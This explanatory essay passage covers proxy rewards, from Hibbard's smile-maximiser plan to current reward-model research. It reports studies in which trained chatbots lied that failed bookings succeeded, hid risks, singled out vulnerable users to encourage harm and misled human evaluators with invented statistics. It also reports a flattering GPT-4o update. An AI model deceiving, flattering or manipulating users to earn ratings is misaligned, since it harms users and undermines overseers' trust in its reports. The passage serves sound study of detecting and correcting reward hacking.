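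In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), Hibbard tried to address some of these problems. Human agreement would keep correcting the recogniser, and the machine would give heavy weight to long-term happiness so that it would not cause later misery by pursuing immediate pleasure. It would also count people who had died as maximally unhappy.

The last rule repairs a fault he had noticed in 2001. If three people have happiness scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.7. If the unhappy person dies and drops out of the calculation, the average rises to 0.9, so the death improves the machine's score. If the dead person counts as 0, the average falls to 0.6. But a drug that permanently raised all three people to 1 would still give the best possible average. The long-term weighting would discourage a drug that wore off or shortened lives, but not this one.

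Requiring human agreement would not provide the missing protection, even though people can object to the drug. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky argues that the machine would manufacture the agreement by mass-producing imitation programmers who call hydrogen atoms happiness. A perfect recogniser of humans would rule out these imitations, but the machine could still drug the real people whose agreement counts. They would then sincerely say that they were happy, and the machine would take this as confirmation that it had understood happiness correctly.

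Altering people in this way is the error Hibbard admitted in 2012. By then he had refined the goal from happiness to "long-term life satisfaction". He treated the error as an example of a general problem with reinforcement learning that the AI theorists Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey had described. He also maintained that Yudkowsky's argument about tiny smiling faces was mistaken, and said his own admission made that argument moot.

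Yudkowsky's objection about recognisers no longer mattered as a reason to reject the 2001 plan once Hibbard had abandoned it. But a designer could stop the machine from altering people and still give it a recogniser that accepts molecular faces, so Hibbard's admission does not settle whether the objection was right.

### Asking people as they are now

In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard replaces the plan with a machine built in two stages. The first stage only learns. It observes people as they talk to many separate AI systems of roughly human ability, and builds a model of the world that includes each person and what that person values. Hibbard proves that this stage has no reason to do anything except report the most probable model. It scores each model by how well the model explains past events, which the report cannot change.

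The second stage uses the model to predict possible futures and chooses actions that lead to the ones people value most. To rate a future, Hibbard has the machine simulate each person *as they are today* and let that simulated person explore an interactive picture of the future and rate it from 0 to 1. Asking the simulated people living in that future how satisfied they are would be simplest, but it would repeat the mistake he had just admitted, because the machine could change people until they gave high ratings.

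Suppose the machine is comparing a future in which everyone takes a euphoric drug with one in which everyone has better health and more free time. People in the drugged future would rate it 1, and people in the healthier one would rate theirs 0.8. If these ratings counted, the machine would choose the drug. Hibbard's rule instead uses the ratings of people today, who might give the drugged future 0.1 and the healthier one 0.8, so the machine chooses better health. It gains nothing by altering people, because the altered people's ratings don't count.

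If *u* is a person's rating of a future, the machine's score for that future is the average of *f*(*u*) over everyone alive when the machine starts. Hibbard requires *f* to rise more steeply for low ratings than for high ones, as the square root does. With the square root, raising somebody's rating from 0.1 to 0.2 would add about 0.13 to their term in the average, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 would add about 0.05, so helping the worst off would raise the score most. Using a fixed list of people also removes any incentive to create new ones who are easily pleased.

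Hibbard admits he can't prove the second stage safe. The simulated people look at a future without living in it, and real people's preferences are often too inconsistent to express as a single number. He also leaves open whether the machine should update its list of people and their values. If it never does, one generation's values will govern everyone born later. If it does, changes in people's values will alter its goals, including changes the machine has caused.

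Hibbard (2019), looking back on this work in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, noted that the design was computable in principle but not in practice. He also called it an interesting question how present people would rate futures in which their own values had changed. The answer matters because people might reject the drug and still approve a long series of small changes, each of which looked like an improvement.

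He was more confident about the worst outcomes. He argued that every sane person gives human extinction nearly the lowest possible rating, so the machine would never choose it or anything else that a large majority abhors. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, an online essay, questions the assumption that people can see what is wrong with a future when they explore it. Any inspection is far simpler than the future it covers, so a search for the highest-rated future will favour one that looks as good as possible to the inspectors. People in such a future might do little except proclaim their happiness in case somebody is watching, and the essay points out that truly happy people don't spend all their time doing that.

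The essay argues that picking at random from the futures people would find acceptable is safer than picking the one they rate highest, because few acceptable futures happen to be good at fooling inspectors. Hibbard's machine picks the highest-rated future. His change removes the reward for altering the people in a future, but the machine still gains from misleading the people who judge that future.

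### When the reward is a thumbs-up

Chatbot developers have run into milder versions of these problems, because many of them use people's approval as a reward. In *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Muehlhauser, Hibbard warned that people would want close, personal relationships with AI systems, which would make it easier for the systems to manipulate them.

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered people and endorsed doubtful ideas, days after releasing it to ChatGPT users. In its published explanation, OpenAI said that one of several changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert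 testers thought the model's manner was slightly off, but none of the company's tests before release specifically measured flattery.

The problem was that people can like an answer at the time even if it doesn't serve them well. A computer can count thumbs-ups without error, so nothing was misread.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far training on such ratings could go. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already behaved almost entirely properly. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and training then made the well-rated kinds of reply more common. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings:

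- In one, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user couldn't see. It learned to say that the booking had gone through.
- In another, the user was wondering whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
- Users who described a destructive urge, such as a wish to use drugs again, learned from the chatbot that they should go ahead.
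- Users with political opinions got strong agreement, however extreme the opinions were.

The smoking example comes closest to the error Hibbard admitted. Williams and colleagues set up the simulation so that users who took the harmful step enjoyed it and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot therefore earned its ratings by first changing what the user did. They concede this setup is unrealistic.

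They also tested what happens when only some users reward bad advice. In the conversations about destructive urges, only 2% of the simulated users responded well to encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions, encouraged them, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language were no different from the original model's, so they hid this behaviour much as the Waterbirds network's average accuracy hid its failures.

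Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful advice, but it improved the model's scores on the public tests. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

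The researchers had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied, and it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answers. If it does, asking the model whether it means well would not have uncovered the problem.

These users were simulated, and real people might be harder or easier to manipulate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the method of learning from comparisons that Christiano and colleagues used.) They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Rewards for answers came from one of two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of answers to this kind of question and the other to their judgements of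 chatbot answers in general. The programming model earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests, which roughly imitated how people checked programs.

People then judged whether the answers were right, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. They earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in answers people approved (percentage points) | Judgements that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after training |
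|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward fitted to judgements of this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward fitted to general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely increased the number of correct answers in any of the three cases, but people approved more of the answers. The question-answering model became better at arguing for wrong answers, using invented statistics or selective quotations. The programming model wrote wrong programs that were harder to read and that passed all the tests people ran. People spent slightly longer on the programs after training (558 seconds on average, compared with 540), so they were not checking less carefully.

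Wen and colleagues also trained the models with a reward based on the correct answers. People were misled far less often, which suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general. The models had only 7 billion parameters, and the time limits and choice of tasks made mistakes hard to spot. Today's models make fewer errors on tasks like these, so people would have fewer wrong answers to accept, but the remaining errors would not necessarily be easier to notice.

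### Reporting the truth or what people would believe

Wen and colleagues had the right answers, so they could measure how often people were fooled. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, described what happens when nobody has the right answers, a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge.

Its main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault with a camera inside. A thief might take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the lens. A person watching the camera would see nothing wrong, but the AI may have information about the theft in its internal activity, because it needs to predict what will happen in the vault. The developers would like to train a reporter, another program that reads the AI's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

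They can train the reporter on cases in which people know the answer, but two different reporters would do equally well on these. One translates the AI's information about the diamond into an answer. The other answers with whatever a person looking at the camera would conclude. They disagree only when the person would be fooled, and people cannot label these conflict cases correctly. If people have unknowingly mislabelled a few of them in the training data, training will favour the reporter that predicts human opinion.

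The same difficulty faces anyone who wants a perfect measure of happiness. People can check a reporter against cases where they can tell who is happy. A reporter that reports what an observer would think would pass, and so would one that reports what people would claim about themselves. Both would then be wrong about the nervous population that smiles politely, if it hid its feelings well.

The Alignment Research Center was looking for a method that would work in the worst case, so its failure to find one doesn't imply that training usually produces the wrong reporter. A reporter that predicts human opinions needs a model of the human, which may be harder to learn than a direct translation. But language models learn a lot about what people would say from the text they train on, which could make the wrong reporter easier to learn.

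### Would the machine come to value smiles at all?

Nearly all of this assumes that a machine rewarded for smiles ends up pursuing smiles, or the reward they bring. An alignment researcher questioned this assumption in a 2022 online essay. In the essay's example, someone watches a capable AI through a webcam and presses a reward button whenever its behaviour makes them smile. People usually predict that the AI will eventually seize the button or paralyse the watcher's face into a smile. The researcher points out that reward during training only strengthens whatever internal processes led to the rewarded action. If the AI told a joke, it may become more likely to tell jokes when somebody is nearby, and this habit need not involve any goal about smiles.

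On this account, the AI would end up with many such habits, each triggered by particular circumstances. The essay's author thought something would probably still go wrong, perhaps badly, but that nobody could say what it would be.

Others replied that training favours compact solutions. A general ability to solve problems and a few simple aims take up less of a network than a separate habit for every situation, so a system trained on many different tasks should tend to develop them. Those aims might have little to do with smiles, as long as they closely matched the reward in training. Critics said that planning everything from first principles is slow and wasteful, and that people, the only general intelligences anyone has studied, don't do it. One participant who had often told stories like the smiley face scenario said they were meant as examples of outcomes that nobody knew how to rule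 out, never as predictions.

This matters more for some parts of Hibbard's plan than for others. Where reward only reinforces behaviour, the machine might well learn habits without ever coming to want smiles. But Hibbard's machine would also value predicted happiness, and if it ranks its plans by predicted smiles, it will choose the plan with the most predicted smiles, whether or not training has also made it want them.

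Current chatbots provide some evidence about the other part. Williams and colleagues found that the harmful behaviour their models learned in one kind of conversation regularly appeared in similar ones, and often in quite different ones. A single narrow habit wouldn't explain this, but a collection of fairly general habits could explain it as easily as a goal of earning good ratings. Under either explanation, the user in the booking task would arrive at the airport without a ticket.

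## How can a proxy be detected and corrected?

Engineers can look for a proxy before they use a recogniser's score as a reward, and if they find one, they can try to train it out of the recogniser. They can also limit how far a machine goes in raising the score. These methods help in experiments, but most require somebody to suspect the right proxy first.

### Testing on conflict cases

The most direct test is to score the recogniser only on inputs where the suspected proxy and the intended concept would give different labels. For a smile recogniser, these could be photographs of grimaces, dolls and painted smiles.

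RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, does this with writing style. Each question has a right answer and a wrong one, and both come in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons. The right answer has the more elaborate style in three, the styles match in three, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the other three.

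In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model on a public preference dataset and gave it this test. It chose the right answer 87.6% of the time when style favoured that answer, 70.6% when the styles matched, and 42.4% when style favoured the wrong answer. The overall accuracy of 66.9% would have hidden that the model did worse than chance on the conflict cases. In public preference datasets, the longer answer is preferred only 56% to 63% of the time, but reward models trained on them tend to turn this mild preference for length into a strong one.

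A conflict-case test covers only the proxies its designers thought of. None of the nine comparisons varies how certain an answer sounds, for example, so a reward model could do well on all of them and still favour confident wording.

### Changing one feature at a time

Engineers can test whether a classifier relies on a suspected feature by changing only that feature in an input and checking whether the score moves. A mistake on a painted smile is less informative because the painting differs from a real smile in many ways, and any of them could have caused the mistake. DeGrave and colleagues used the single-feature test when they swapped the markers on chest X-rays. *SteerRM* (2026) applies it to text by scoring pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted and one plain. The difference between the two scores measures how much formatting affects the reward model's output.

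Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, turned this into a general definition. For any feature *A*, a language model rewrites an answer twice, once so that it has the feature and once so that it doesn't, and changes as little else as possible. The strength of the bias is the average of

score(answer with *A*) − score(answer without *A*)

over many questions. A positive number alone does not make the preference a bias, because some features deserve a higher score. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy therefore also asked a stronger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which version was better. They counted a feature as a bias only if the reward model favoured it and the stronger model usually did not.

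In a test of seven formatting features, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model, favoured only bold text on 512 varied questions. On 64 requests for everyday how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. A test on a broad sample can therefore miss a preference that appears only with one kind of question.

Changing only one thing about an answer is also hard. Adding a quotation, for instance, makes the answer longer, and the reward model may be responding to the length. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy told the rewriting models to preserve length and content, and used three models from different companies so that the accidental changes would differ. *RewardExplainer* (2026) keeps a suspected bias only if it passes a test of this kind in both directions and comes from a case where the reward model disagreed with people.

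### Searching for biases automatically

In the formatting tests, the researchers already knew which features they suspected. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy also built a program that searches for suspect features. For each of 20 topics, a language model reads a set of scored answers and proposes features that the high-scoring ones share. The program measures each proposed feature, keeps those that the reward model favors most and the stronger model favors least, and requests variations on them. It then repeats the process and checks the remaining features on new questions.

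This produced 17 candidates from seven of the topics, and 10 of them held up on a final set of questions that the program had not used. One was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. The search got there because one of the original answers happened to contain a typing error:

| Step | Feature | Change in the reward model's score | How often the stronger model preferred it |
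|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

An engineer listing likely proxies would probably never have thought of this one. It has no connection with quality, and it takes almost no effort to produce.

The program may describe a bias too narrowly. On questions about events that never happened, it found that the reward model gave higher scores to answers with a short quotation from a named official. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy suspected a broader bias, so they tested answers with specific made-up details of any kind. These details raised the score by an average of 2.52, although the stronger model preferred answers with them only 15.6% of the time. Training the reward model to ignore quotations from officials might have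 left its broader preference for invented details in place.

The search cannot find an error that the stronger model shares with the reward model. It also avoids features that would need major changes to an answer, because the two versions would then differ in too many ways. It therefore looks mainly at answers close to ordinary ones and could miss a case like the molecular smiley face, which is not a small edit of a smiling person. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) instead uses the reward model to guide a search for individual inputs that the model gets wrong. But Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy point out that individual failures found in earlier work of this type do not easily translate into a description of a general bias.

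### Looking inside the recogniser

Engineers can also examine the recogniser's internal activity. *SteerRM* uses sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into a large number of separate features, only a few of which are active at once. It finds the features that respond differently to formatted and plain versions of the same answer, and suppresses them whenever the reward model scores an answer, without retraining the model. In the main configuration, this raised accuracy by 10.3 percentage points on the RM-Bench comparisons where style favours the wrong answer, and lowered it by 5.5 points where style favours the right one.

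Fein and colleagues used a simpler method. They compared the reward model's internal activity on long and short answers to the same question, took the average difference as the direction that represents length, and removed the activity along that direction before the model scored an answer. They used this method only on the simpler biases they had found.

Both methods start from pairs built around a chosen feature, so, like conflict-case tests, they can miss proxies that nobody thought to test. They could reveal how a smile recogniser represents painted smiles, but only if engineers supplied examples. They also work best when the network represents the proxy separately from the intended concept. If a recogniser uses the same internal feature for mouth shape in real and painted smiles, suppressing that feature would impair recognition of both.

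### HappyFaces

The HappyFaces benchmark, created by the company Aligned AI, reproduces the original scenario on a small scale. It consists of photographs of faces with a word printed on them. In the labelled photographs, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every other face has the word "SAD". A network trained on them could learn to recognise expressions or to read the words, and either rule would fit every label. The two rules give different answers for a frowning face marked "HAPPY", and the labels don't determine which one the network will follow.

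Waterbirds has a few labelled exceptions, but HappyFaces has none. The algorithm also receives a second, unlabelled set of photographs, in which some faces carry the wrong word, and must produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words. A person can then identify the intended classifier by checking which one is right about a frowning face marked "HAPPY".

Asking this way takes very little of the person's time. If the unlabelled set contains 1,000 conflict cases, one choice between two classifiers settles them all, whereas ordinary labelling would settle them one at a time. Aligned AI uses the term "concept extrapolation" for the general skill of safely extending a concept defined in a narrow situation to a wider one.

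The final test uses equal numbers of all four combinations of face and word, and averages the accuracy of the two classifiers. An algorithm that learned only to read and submitted the same classifier twice would get 100% on words and 50% on expressions, averaging 75%. Two classifiers that were right on the ordinary photographs and guessed on the conflict cases would also average 75%. Therefore, only scores above 75% show that an algorithm has begun to separate the two features.

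The difficulty depends on the mix rate, the share of unlabelled photographs that are conflict cases. When Aligned AI introduced the benchmark, it compared two versions of its own method with an existing one called Diversify and Disambiguate. The best result at a mix rate of 10% was 0.925, and the best average over mix rates from 0% to 30% was 0.903.

Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn developed Diversify and Disambiguate, which has two stages. The first stage trains several classifiers together to label the labelled photographs correctly while making their answers on the unlabelled ones as statistically independent as possible. Training also keeps each classifier's proportion of "happy" answers close to the proportion in the labelled set, so that none can meet this requirement by always giving the same answer. In the second stage, a person labels a few of the photographs on which the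 classifiers disagree most, and the engineers keep the classifier that fits those labels best.

The method works best at a mix rate of around 50%. Mutual information measures how much one yes-or-no answer reveals about another, from 0 bits (nothing) to 1 bit (everything). If the word is wrong on half of the unlabelled faces, it reveals nothing about the expression, so the two intended classifiers have a mutual information of 0, which is what training rewards. If the word is wrong on only 10% of them, the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Training then penalises the intended pair and favours a less closely related pair, even if neither classifier in it corresponds to anything a person would recognise.

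Some online commenters thought the benchmark measured something simpler, because an algorithm could sort the unlabelled photographs into four groups by appearance, use the labelled photographs to identify two of them, and build both classifiers from the result. Another worry was that contestants could cheat by cropping out the word, although doing so would be ordinary good engineering in a product. The designers replied that HappyFaces was meant as a simplified model of a tool for engineers who monitor a system in use.

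HappyFaces also has only two rules to choose from, and its unlabelled photographs already contain the conflict cases, whereas nobody can photograph a molecular smiley face before a machine has built one. Its designers eventually want a method that could notice the ambiguity from a single image, or from an image the machine predicts. This would matter a great deal for Hibbard's plan, because a machine that planned to build molecular faces could predict what they would look like and ask about them first, even though Yudkowsky doubted that people could think of all the borderline cases in advance. People would still have to understand the images, and an image of a contented person on a drug would be harder to understand than one of a molecular face.

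### Training on the exceptions

If engineers know the proxy and have some labelled conflict cases, they can use worst-group training, which reduces the error of whichever group currently has the highest error. Ordinary training reduces the average error, which can be low even if the network does badly on a rare group. Worst-group training keeps a weight for each group and increases the weight of groups with high error. In Waterbirds, the 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land could then count for more than the thousand or so of waterbirds on water.

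Sagawa and colleagues, who developed this version, found that it needed extra limits on how closely the network fits its training data. A large network can memorise 56 pictures, which leaves no errors in that group to reduce. The method also protects only the groups that engineers have defined. A network that did well on all four combinations of bird and background could still rely on something else, such as the camera angle.

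Another approach starts with a network already trained in the ordinary way. The early layers of an image classifier turn a picture into a list of features, and the last layer weighs those features to reach an answer. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues showed in 2022 that networks which rely on a shortcut have often learned the intended feature too but give it too little weight. They left the early layers unchanged and retrained only the last one on a small balanced set, in which each background appeared equally often with each kind of bird. This takes little compute and needs few exceptions to the shortcut. But it can't supply a feature that the early layers never learned, which may have been the problem with the vehicles in the experiment by Shah and colleagues.

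Neither method would work with the labelled photographs in HappyFaces, because they contain no exceptions to emphasise.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet used a related idea to correct their reward model, retraining it with a separate weight for each pair of answers in the training data. To choose the weights, they sampled many slightly altered versions of the original model. If the versions that fitted a pair better also tended to do worse on comparisons where style favoured the wrong answer, that pair was probably teaching the model to rely on style and should count for less. They then calculated the weights that should raise accuracy on those comparisons and lower it where style favoured the right answer.

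| Reward model | Style favours the right answer | Styles match | Style favours the wrong answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Reweighted, 3 targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |
| Reweighted, 15 targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% |

Reweighting with three targets cut the gap between the easiest and hardest comparisons from 45 points to 17. The new model relied much less on style, but it was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the styles matched. It also scored 1.4 points lower on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, and the version with 15 targets scored 4.3 points lower.

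One side effect was a collapse in accuracy on sensitive questions that a chatbot should answer. Each weight belongs to a particular training pair, so the researchers could trace most of the damage to a small class of pairs, and they confirmed this by experiment. The version with 15 targets therefore treats each subject area separately. The weights also reduced the style bias in a smaller and a larger model of the same family, and partly reduced it in a model from another company, which suggests that much of the bias came from the data.

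### Limiting how far a machine can optimise

Engineers can also assume the reward has flaws they haven't found and limit how far the machine optimises it. A common method is to start with a policy that behaves acceptably and penalise the machine for moving away from it.

Language model developers often use the KL divergence as the penalty, but Kwa and colleagues showed that it can fail if the reward model enormously overrates some rare outputs. A policy can then earn a very high score by producing those outputs slightly more often, which hardly changes the KL divergence.

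The chi-squared divergence, *D*, is stricter. Each action has a ratio, which is how often the new policy takes it divided by how often the starting policy does. *D* is the average of (ratio − 1)², weighted by how often the starting policy takes each action. If the starting policy shows the camera a drawing of a smile once in 1,000 actions and the new policy does so once in 10, the ratio is 100, and this action alone adds about 9.8 to *D*. If the new policy does this and the starting policy never does, *D* is infinite.

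Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, compared a penalty of this kind, called ORPO, with a stronger safeguard. They assumed that the true reward has a correlation of *r* with the proxy reward on the things the starting policy does, and can be anything at all elsewhere. The system then trains against the worst reward that meets this condition. If *g* is its average gain in proxy reward, and the rewards are measured in standard deviations under the starting policy, its gain in true reward is at least

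*r*·*g* − √(1 − *r*²) · √(*D* − *g*²).

Suppose *r* is 0.4 and the system raises its proxy reward by one standard deviation. If *D* is 1.1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.11. If *D* is 2, the formula guarantees only that the true reward won't fall by more than 0.52. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the system gains its proxy reward without changing its behaviour more than necessary. There is no guarantee for anything the starting policy never does.

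Liu and colleagues tried both methods on five tasks, training on the proxy reward and then measuring the true reward. Four were simulations of cars merging into traffic, lockdown policy in a pandemic, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and a robot that waters tomatoes but gets a misplaced bonus for standing at the sprinkler. In the fifth, a language model was trained on the scores of a small reward model, and a much larger reward model supplied the true reward. Higher numbers are better, and the scales differ between tasks.

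| Task | True reward: starting policy | True reward: penalty | True reward: worst-case training | Worst-case reward: penalty | Worst-case reward: worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin (true reward in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
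| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Worst-case training greatly improved the worst-case reward in four of the five tasks, and always left the system better off than the starting policy. The penalty gave a higher true reward in three tasks, but it left the system worse off than the starting policy in the pandemic task, where the proxy omitted political costs. The very large negative rewards come from reward functions designed by an adversary. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these may be implausible, so part of the worst-case improvement may be protection against things that would never happen.

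They also tested an ensemble, training a system on the average score of several reward models in the hope that their errors would cancel out. Averaging five small reward models, trained on the same data from different random starting points, raised the language model's true reward from 15.97 to 16.12, less than a third of the gain from the penalty. Averaging does little to correct errors that all the models share, and models trained on the same data are likely to share many.

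The results of worst-case training depend heavily on *r*, which nobody knows in a real application. In the tomato task, values of *r* from 0.2 to 0.6 gave true rewards between 6.65 and 8.24. With *r* at 0.1, or at 0.7 and above, the true reward was about 1 or less, far below the starting policy's 5.96. Liu and colleagues chose *r* for each task by trying nine values and comparing worst-case results, which doesn't require knowing the true reward.

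In Hibbard's plan, a strict limit of this kind would stop the machine from building molecular smiley faces, since no sensible starting policy builds them. It would also stop the machine from doing anything else the starting policy never does, including things people would welcome.

### Replacing one bias with another

Many engineers remove biases one at a time. For example, they notice that a reward model favours long answers, add a length penalty, and confirm that the preference has gone. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) argues that this can replace one bias with another, because training still pushes the system to raise its score and it will use whichever proxy remains.

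They showed this with a small open language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the same Skywork reward model that rewarded triple spaces. They trained the language model with reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for each 100 tokens (word pieces) in an answer. They used penalties of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
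|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error (gap between confidence and accuracy) | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty worked as intended, and the multiple-choice test showed no damage. But with the larger penalty, the model answered fewer open-ended questions correctly and stated more confidence in its answers. Training without a penalty had caused neither problem, so the penalty was responsible. The changes at penalty 4 were in the same direction, but most were too small to be sure of.

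Lamparth and colleagues think the reason is that short answers leave less room for hedging, and reward models tend to favour answers that don't hedge. They did not test directly whether the system relied more on confidence after training. The experiment also covers only one language model, one reward model and one set of prompts, and the fall in accuracy at penalty 8 varied considerably between runs. Other researchers had already seen something similar when they trained three different models with a length penalty and found that the remaining problem was excessive refusals.

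#### Why a fixed test set cannot settle it

Engineers usually check a correction by running the reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score calculated from such a set can always tell whether a bias has been removed or has only moved, even if the testers know the true reward of every answer. The outcome also depends on which answers the language model tends to produce, and the fixed set contains no information about that.

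A simplified version of their proof shows how this works. Suppose a reward model's score is quality + length + confidence, but people care only about quality. Engineers remove length, so the score becomes quality + confidence. The three features vary in a bell curve among the language model's own answers, and training shifts the model towards higher scores with a standard penalty for moving away from its starting point. Removing length from the score then changes the average quality of the trained model's answers by

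−covariance(length, quality),

and their average confidence by

−covariance(length, confidence),

where both covariances describe the language model's answers before training. A covariance is positive if two features tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Four language models could therefore train on exactly the same corrected reward and end up in four different places:

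| In the model's own answers, length goes with | Quality after the correction | Confidence after the correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quality | Rises | Unchanged | The correction works |
| Lower quality and lower confidence | Rises | Rises | It works, but a second bias grows |
| Higher quality and lower confidence | Falls | Rises | One bias has replaced another, and the answers are worse |
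| Higher quality | Falls | Unchanged | The correction has gone too far |

The reward model and the test set are the same in every row, so every test score is the same too.

Fixed tests are still useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with performance when a system picked the best of many answers, and 0.61 with performance when it trained by reinforcement learning. Benchmark scores like these would help a developer choose between reward models, but the developer could not rely on them to confirm that a correction had worked.

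The problem also affects published methods. Lamparth and colleagues tested one that estimates how the score typically rises with length and subtracts the trend. Across all answers pooled, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a system choosing among answers compares only answers to the same question, and within questions the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Several reward models switched to favouring shorter answers.

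Fein and colleagues' internal correction did better, reducing the correlation within questions on all five reward models. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers, the correction improved the picks for four models and made them worse for the fifth. Some researchers worked on both papers, so they were partly testing their own method.

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published corrections. In five of them, the true reward fell in at least one setting. Another 12 reported that the true reward rose for the trained system's answers, but did not report what happened to other biases. The remaining 13 did not measure the true reward of the trained system's answers. None of the 30 therefore provided the evidence needed to show that a bias had been removed and not just replaced by another.

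#### The recommended test

The missing evidence has to come from the answers that a system produces when it optimises the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues recommend that anyone claiming to have removed a bias should:

- optimise a language model against both the original and the corrected reward, either by picking the best of many answers or with a short run of reinforcement learning;
- measure how the true quality of the answers changes, using a judge that does not share the reward model's criteria;
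- measure features that the correction did not target, including at least length, confidence and flattery;
- repeat this with at least two language models from different families, because the outcome can differ between them;
- report how widely the scores vary before and after the correction, since halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged but makes the system optimise less hard.

They prove that the first three steps are enough to tell the four outcomes in the table apart if the list of features is complete. The list will never be complete, so a successful test shows only that the bias has not moved to any listed feature. An automatic search of the kind described above could suggest features to add, and the measurements would then have to be repeated on the optimised answers.

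Smile recognisers would face the same problem. If engineers labelled molecular faces "not a smile", their machine might start making dolls, and after that something they had no name for. The model that Beigi and colleagues trained on programming tests did much the same. After the researchers blocked two weaknesses, it exploited the one that remained. Each round of correction might still make fakes harder to produce, and real smiles might eventually become the easiest way to score. But this depends on how many easy fakes are left, which nobody can count beforehand.

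### Correcting labels while the system runs

Since engineers can't list every proxy in advance, they can let the machine act, look at what it produces, label the mistakes and retrain the recogniser. Hibbard had adopted a version of this by 2004, and reward models trained on human comparisons are corrected in the same way when people keep judging new behaviour during training. Nobody has to predict where the proxy and the intended concept will conflict, because those cases appear in what the machine produces. The new labels also cover the kinds of input that the machine has learned to seek out, which a fixed test set may not contain.

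People can correct a proxy only if they see a mistake, recognise it as one, and can still change the system. These conditions held when OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, since users noticed the problem and the company could restore the previous version within days. When a robot hand only seemed to grasp a ball, people saw the behaviour but did not recognise it as a mistake, so their labels reinforced it.

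How quickly people notice a mistake depends on how many actions they check. Suppose one in 1,000 of a machine's actions produces a false smile, and people check 100 random actions a day. They have about a 10% chance of finding a false smile each day, so finding one takes about ten days on average. That is fast enough if ten days of false smiles do little harm and the engineers can retrain the machine afterwards, but far too slow if the machine can do something irreversible within a day. Checking 5,000 actions a day would almost certainly reveal the problem on the first day.

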